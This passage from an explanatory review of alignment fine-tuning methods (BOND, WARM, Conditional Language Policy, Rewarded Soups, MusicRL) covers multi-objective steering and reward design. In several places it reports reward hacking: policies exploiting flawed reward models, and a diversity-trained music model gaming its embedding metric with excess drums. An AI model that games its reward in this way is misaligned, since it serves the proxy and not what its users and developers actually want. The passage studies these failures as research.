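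### Does BOND resist reward hacking?

Gui and colleagues define a win by the same reward that ranks the samples. If that reward is a flawed model of human judgment, Best-of-N is nearly optimal at satisfying the flawed model. BOND's experiments have a similar limitation, because the Gemma curves show that J-BOND earns more reward for the same drift, but they measure reward with the model used to train the policy. Sessa and colleagues did not use a separate control model, as the WARM experiments did, or look for the point at which further training makes answers worse.

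The BOND paper only conjectures that its method is more robust to reward hacking, because it ignores the size of scores and concentrates on avoiding bad answers. The first reason has some merit. If a reward model scores a strange answer five points too high, the optimal policy in ordinary RLHF with β at 0.1 multiplies that answer's probability by an extra e^50 before rescaling. Best-of-16 can make it at most sixteen times as likely.

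But this limit rises with every round when the anchor moves. After twenty ideal rounds, N exceeds a million, and an answer that the reference policy gives once in a million times could become the usual one if the reward model ranks it first. Ignoring the size of scores also doesn't help when the ranking is wrong. If a reward model scores confident errors above hedged truths, Best-of-N selects the errors, and a policy that imitates it learns to write them.

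*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* later proved a precise version of this difficulty. The proof uses a reward model that gives the same top score to every answer in a small region of possible answers, so no method that relies on the model can tell those answers apart. The proof then places all the true value on the part of the region that the chosen method selects least. The method therefore misses most of the value, even though the reward model misorders few pairs overall. This applies to any way of using the reward model, so imitating Best-of-N more accurately doesn't solve the problem for BOND.

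Beirami and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-N Alignment Policy*, find very good trade-offs between win rate and drift with N below 1,000. Repeated Best-of-2 would pass that level in ten ideal rounds. Wins are again measured by the same reward that ranks the samples. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, note that quality can fall when N is too large, because of reward hacking.

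Their own results concern using Best-of-N to make training data for reward models. The simplest method pairs the best of N answers with an independently drawn one. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on enough such pairs learns log(π_BoN/π_ref). Without ties, this equals (N − 1) log p plus a constant, where log p is BOND's reward. A larger N makes each comparison clearer but leaves fewer comparisons between middling answers, so the training data may contain little evidence about the distinctions that a policy needs early in training.

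Best-of-N is also not always the best use of data. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, a theoretical study of generating strings of bits, compares it with supervised fine-tuning on good examples. When one of the models under consideration fits the task exactly, fine-tuning outperforms best-of-N because it handles long responses better.

### Use in Google's models

In the 2024 version of the paper, Sessa and colleagues state that Google used J-BOND to fine-tune several released models: Gemma 1.1 (2B and 7B), RecurrentGemma (2B and 9B) and CodeGemma 1.1, a model for programming. They also state that Gemma 1.1 7B outperformed Mistral 7B v0.2 on safety and on following instructions. That comparison is between whole models, so it can't show how much J-BOND contributed.

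A year later, Google used "improved versions" of BOND, WARM and WARP in the reinforcement learning stage of Gemma 3, according to *Gemma 3 Technical Report*. WARP, another method from Ramé and colleagues, extends weight averaging from reward models to policies by training several policies and merging their weights. Cideron did not co-author the WARP paper.

Gemma 3's rewards came from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, from running code, and from checking maths answers against known solutions. J-BOND as published is poorly suited to right-or-wrong rewards like the last two. If the anchor solves a problem 10% of the time, a wrong answer from the policy scores below both anchor answers only 1% of the time, and the better of the two anchor answers is wrong 81% of the time. The Gemma team's description of its post-training doesn't explain what the improvements were.

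The new 27-billion-parameter model scored 89.0% on MATH, compared with 55.6% for Gemma 2. Its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous chatbots, was 1338, compared with 1220 for Gemma 2. But the team also changed the data and the architecture, and trained the new models to imitate a larger one. Its ablations, which test changes one at a time, cover only architecture and vision, so they don't measure how much BOND or WARM added.

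The evidence for later models is weaker. In the post-training section of *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google describes using more computation for reinforcement learning and relying more on verifiable rewards and on models that generate feedback, but doesn't name BOND, WARM or WARP. Google describes Gemma 4's post-training as similar to the previous generation's, which suggests that some of the methods carried over but doesn't establish which ones.

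## Balancing several objectives, in text and in music

WARM and BOND both work with a single reward, but developers usually have several aims, and these can conflict. A more detailed summary is more informative but has more chances to be wrong. Developers usually give each reward a weight and train on the total, for example 0.7 times a factuality score plus 0.3 times a quality score. They have to choose these weights before training, so getting a different balance means training another model, as Roit and colleagues did to compare a lighter and a heavier penalty for drift.

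Multi-objective fine-tuning aims to offer the whole range of balances between rewards at once. Researchers judge it by its Pareto front, the set of results in which no reward can improve without another getting worse. On a graph with one reward on each axis, a front further from the origin means better answers. A long, evenly spaced front means that changing the rewards' weights changes the model's behaviour, a property called steerability. A model can give good answers but lack steerability if it writes much the same summary whatever the weighting.

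### Mixing separately trained models

Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one policy for each reward and then mixed the policies' weights:

θ = λ·θ_1 + (1 − λ)·θ_2

The mixture works because the policies start from the same fine-tuned model, which gives them the linear mode connectivity that WARM also relies on. A user can choose λ after training, and the mixture takes no more compute to run than one model.

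The alternative, which takes more compute, is to train a separate policy for every weighting. The team compared the two approaches on summarisation with LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, by measuring the area between each front and an ideal point (smaller is better). Rewarded Soups, with two training runs, did about as well as the separate policies. Its area was 0.367 compared with 0.340 for news articles, and 1.176 compared with 1.186 for Reddit posts.

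### Conditional Language Policy

Rewarded Soups never trains the mixtures themselves. *Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the model under many different mixtures. Cideron is thirteenth of the paper's twenty authors, all from Google.

Conditional Language Policy (CLP) keeps one copy of some or all of the model's parameters for each reward. The copies start out identical. A training step works like this:

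1. The program draws a prompt and a random reward weighting. It can also draw a random strength for the KL penalty.
2. It mixes the copies according to the weighting, which gives one ordinary network.
3. This network writes an answer, and every reward model scores it.
4. The program combines the scores using the same weighting, subtracts the KL penalty and updates the copies to make high-scoring answers more likely.

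Suppose a parameter is 0.4 in one copy and 0.2 in the other, and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The network then uses 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.34. Each update changes both copies, in the proportion 7 to 3, so each copy learns from both rewards and learns to work as part of a mixture. When the KL penalty is stronger, the program also mixes in the reference policy. If the parameter is 0.1 in the reference policy, and that policy gets half the weight, the result is 0.5 × 0.34 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.22.

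Wang and colleagues tried three versions, which differ in how much of the network they copy for each reward. The full version copies all of it. The attention-only version copies the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, and adds only about 20% as much memory as the full version. The last-layer version copies only the layer that scores each possible next token. The team compared all three with Rewarded Soups and with a prompting method that also trains on random weightings but puts them in the prompt as text.

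### Results on summarisation

Most of the experiments used XSum, with T5 models of 220 million parameters as policies. The three rewards were an entailment score, ROUGE (which measures word overlap with a reference summary) and a learned score for summary quality. These rewards conflict because the entailment score favours short summaries, while the other two favour longer, more descriptive ones.

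With two rewards, CLP and prompting mostly produced better Pareto fronts than Rewarded Soups. The full and attention-only versions of CLP had long, evenly spaced fronts, while the results from prompting and the last-layer version bunched together. Both the full and attention-only versions were steerable after 10,000 training steps. Prompting took 60,000 steps to become somewhat steerable, and it was still less steerable than they were.

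With all three rewards, Rewarded Soups did best at the extreme weightings, where all the weight is on one reward. This is expected, since there it is a policy trained on that reward alone. The full version of CLP did better at every intermediate weighting tested.

Prompting depended heavily on model size. Its front collapsed to a point with 60 million parameters but spread out much more with 770 million. In a further test on TL;DR with a three-billion-parameter policy, the full and attention-only versions still mostly beat both alternatives. Drawing more of the training weightings from near the extremes made the models more steerable but sometimes slightly reduced quality.

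These fronts plot the same rewards the models trained on. As a separate check, Wang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare the 770-million-parameter models' summaries of 2,000 articles. Gemini judged conciseness when the weighting favoured entailment, and quality when the weighting favoured the quality score. The table shows each version's lead in win rate, in percentage points.

| Version of CLP | Lead over Rewarded Soups | Lead over prompting |
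|---|---|---|
| Full | 4.9 | 11.6 |
| Attention-only | 9.5 | 16.5 |

The last-layer version trailed Rewarded Soups by 3.1 points and roughly tied with prompting. The leads over Rewarded Soups are modest, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other applications would probably need human evaluation too.

CLP can also vary the KL penalty after training. In a test with one fixed reward, it matched a method that runs two models and blends their outputs, while taking about half as long to generate text.

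### When separate training is enough

Wang and colleagues also analysed when combining separately trained models can work. Their theorem covers mixing the models' logits, the scores that determine the probability of each output, rather than their weights. If each model is exactly optimal for its own reward r under a KL penalty of strength β, mixing their logits gives the optimal policy for the mixed reward. This works because the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β), so averaging the rewards has the same effect as averaging the logarithms of the probabilities.

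Real models are only approximately optimal. The guarantee gets weaker as the models' answers overlap less, and it vanishes if one model never gives an answer that the other does.

The paper illustrates the failure with a prompt that has three possible answers. One reward scores them 1, 0 and 0.75, and the other scores them 0, 1 and 0.75. With equal weights, the third answer averages 0.75 and the others 0.5. But without a KL penalty, one specialist always gives the first answer and the other always gives the second, so no mixture of their logits can produce the third. In the team's test of this example, CLP found the third answer but Rewarded Soups did not.

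A KL penalty can make the mixture work. If β is 0.1 and the reference policy gives all three answers equally often, each specialist still gives the third answer about 8% of the time, and an equal mixture of their logits gives it 86% of the time. But with β at 0.01, a specialist would give the third answer about once in 70 billion attempts. Training would then almost never sample that answer, so nothing would keep its logit accurate.

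### Later methods

Some later methods went back to putting the weighting in the prompt, including MO-ODPO and the method in *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026). *One Model for All* adds a penalty when the model's average rewards stray too far from the requested weighting. He and colleagues trained Llama models and measured hypervolume, the area of possible results that a method's front equals or beats. Their method reached 14.2 for humour and helpfulness, against 6.1 for Rewarded Soups, and 10.2 against 8.9 for harmlessness and helpfulness. The main comparison did not include CLP, and reward models rather than people scored the outputs.

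*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) stays closer to CLP. Its method, LambdaMix, leaves the main model unchanged and trains one adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each reward. As in CLP, a random weighting determines both how the adapters are mixed to generate answers and how much each reward counts.

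Karouzos and Aletras tested this on models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. On the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, changing the weighting moved the average helpfulness score by up to 1.93 points and harmlessness by up to 1.98. With the prompting version of CLP, it moved them by only up to 0.30 and 0.38. Prompting therefore still had a weak effect on a model three times the size of Wang and colleagues' largest policy, at least with this training method. Karouzos and Aletras did not test the versions of CLP that mix parameters.

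In CLP's ablations, the model became steerable only when the mixture and the reward weights varied together during training, which supports the method's central design choice. Varying only the mixture reduced the helpfulness range from 1.93 to 0.12, and varying only the reward weights reduced it to 0.14.

On Olmo 3 7B, LambdaMix had a lower hypervolume than a method that trains separate adapters and learns to route between them, both for helpfulness with harmlessness and for maths with instruction-following. However, that method needs three training stages, while LambdaMix needs one.

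### MusicRL

Generating music also involves several objectives, some of them hard to define. In *MusicRL*, Cideron and colleagues fine-tuned MusicLM, a Google model that generates music from a text description. Unlike most of Cideron's papers, *MusicRL* states who did what, naming Cideron and Andrea Agostinelli as the main investigators.

They used three rewards:

- **Text adherence:** a network called MuLan converts the prompt and the audio into vectors, and the reward is the cosine similarity between them.
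- **Audio quality:** a model predicts the score from 1 to 5 that raters would give a clip for sound quality alone.
- **User preference:** a reward model learned from 300,000 comparisons by people using MusicLM on a public Google website. Each user heard two 20-second clips and could award a trophy to one, with no instructions on how to choose.

The first two rewards conflicted very little. Training on quality alone raised the quality score from 3.5 to 4.6, and training on text adherence alone raised the adherence score from 0.58 to 0.71. Training on a weighted sum of the two gave 4.4 for quality and 0.71 for adherence.

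The user preference reward was harder to combine with the rewards for text adherence and quality. The policy began to over-optimise it in under 2,000 steps, while the other two took around 10,000 steps to optimise, so training on all three at once worked less well. Cideron and colleagues instead trained on text adherence and quality first, then on user preference for 1,000 steps. Over-optimising user preference sharply reduced text adherence.

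For the final evaluation, experienced listeners compared clips for 101 prompts, with three raters for each comparison. The win rates below leave out ties.

| Rewards used in training | Win rate against MusicLM |
|---|---|
| Text adherence and quality | 83% |
| User preference | 74% |
| Text adherence and quality, then user preference | 87% |

The model trained in sequence also beat the other two, with win rates of 66% and 62%. These win rates leave out ties, which makes the margins look larger. The 83%, for example, comes from 65% wins, 22% ties and 13% losses, and would be 76% if ties counted as half a win.

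The user-preference reward model predicted the preferred clip only 60% of the time, yet training on it clearly helped. It was about as accurate without the prompt, which suggests that users paid little attention to whether the music matched their description. Users chose the clip with the higher text-adherence score only 51.6% of the time, and the clip with the higher quality score 53.3% of the time. Cideron and colleagues conclude that users were responding largely to something else, which they call musicality. But the people who judged the final models were not the users who supplied the preferences, so the results don't directly show that users liked the new music more.

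Later work on music also found that optimising one reward can damage qualities it doesn't measure. In *MR-FlowDPO* (2025), training on text adherence alone made the rhythm less steady, raising the measure of tempo variation from 7.77 to 8.40. Training on three rewards brought it down to 6.00. However, the music moved further from real recordings, with a standard measure of audio distance rising from 0.78 to 1.76.

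### Quality and variety

*MusicRL* fixed the balance between rewards before training. In *Diversity-Rewarded CFG Distillation*, Cideron, Agostinelli and colleagues (2025) started from the *MusicRL* model trained on text adherence and quality, and built a music model whose balance between quality and variety can be changed after training.

Their method builds on classifier-free guidance (CFG), a common way to improve generated images and audio. At each step, the model computes logits twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty or negative prompt. Guidance then exaggerates the difference:

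z = γ·z_prompt + (1 − γ)·z_negative

The team used γ = 3 and the negative prompt "Bad audio quality." If a token has a logit of 2 with the user's prompt and 1 with the negative prompt, its new logit is 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4. If the two logits are 2 and 3, the new logit is 0. Guidance improves quality, but it doubles the computation and makes the outputs for a given prompt more alike.

To avoid the extra computation, Cideron and colleagues trained the unguided model to imitate the same model with guidance. Training minimises the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, measured on music that the unguided model generates during training. BOND similarly trains a policy to reproduce the results of a procedure that needs more computation.

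Imitation alone would also copy the lack of variety, so they added a reward for it. The model writes two pieces, y_1 and y_2, for the same prompt, and an embedding network E turns each into a vector. The reward is

r_D(y_1, y_2) = 1 − cos( E(y_1), E(y_2) )

The embedding network had learned to place excerpts from the same recording close together and excerpts from different recordings far apart. Two pieces that sound like parts of one recording therefore receive little reward.

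Cideron and colleagues trained one model with no diversity reward and another with a diversity weight of 15, then interpolated between their parameters as in Rewarded Soups. The mixtures did better on the team's automatic measures than models trained directly with intermediate diversity weights. Both models imitate the same guided model, so perhaps they stay similar enough to mix well. The team did not compare interpolation with CLP, but suggests using CLP to keep the guidance strength adjustable.

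Human raters compared the models on quality for 100 prompts and on diversity for 50. The table shows each model's win rate against the original model with guidance, counting a tie as half a win.

| Model, run without guidance | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 78% |
| Imitation only | 50% | 48% |
| Imitation and diversity reward | 41% | 73% |
| Equal mixture of the two trained models | 51% | 57% |

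Imitation reproduced the effects of guidance almost exactly and took half the computation to run. The equal mixture matched guidance on quality and had a small but statistically significant advantage in variety, with 74 wins, 53 losses and 23 ties.

The diversity reward also led to reward hacking. By the embedding network's measure, the model trained for diversity was much more varied than the original (0.60 against 0.46), but raters found the two equally varied. Some of the diversity-trained model's music had excessive background drums, which Cideron and colleagues attribute to a bias in the embedding network. Higher diversity weights also lowered the text-adherence score, so some of the variety probably came from straying from the prompt.

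*DRAGON* (2025) describes a similar problem in another music generator. Training only for diversity raised the diversity score by 41% but distorted the music. Choosing randomly at each step between a diversity reward and an aesthetics reward improved both scores. For images, *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) recommends leaving guidance out of training when variety matters most, and adding a separate term that encourages variety.

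### Flawed rewards

A second reward can sometimes limit the damage from a flawed one. Wang and colleagues gave ROUGE a weight of 10% when testing different KL penalties, to discourage the policy from exploiting the entailment score. This only works if the second reward penalises what the first one misses. If an entailment classifier accepts an invented job title, giving the entailment score more weight won't remove the title.

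In *Rewarded soups*, Ramé and colleagues explicitly make a related assumption, that a user's true preferences are a weighted sum of the rewards. They prove that if this holds and the mixtures cover the Pareto front, one of the mixtures is optimal for that user. The proof does not apply to a user who cares about something that none of the rewards measures.

Steerable models also let users remove a reward that was limiting the effect of another. Karouzos and Aletras point out that a user could lower the weight on harmlessness and get more harmful answers. They recommend that developers test the available settings before release and restrict them where necessary.
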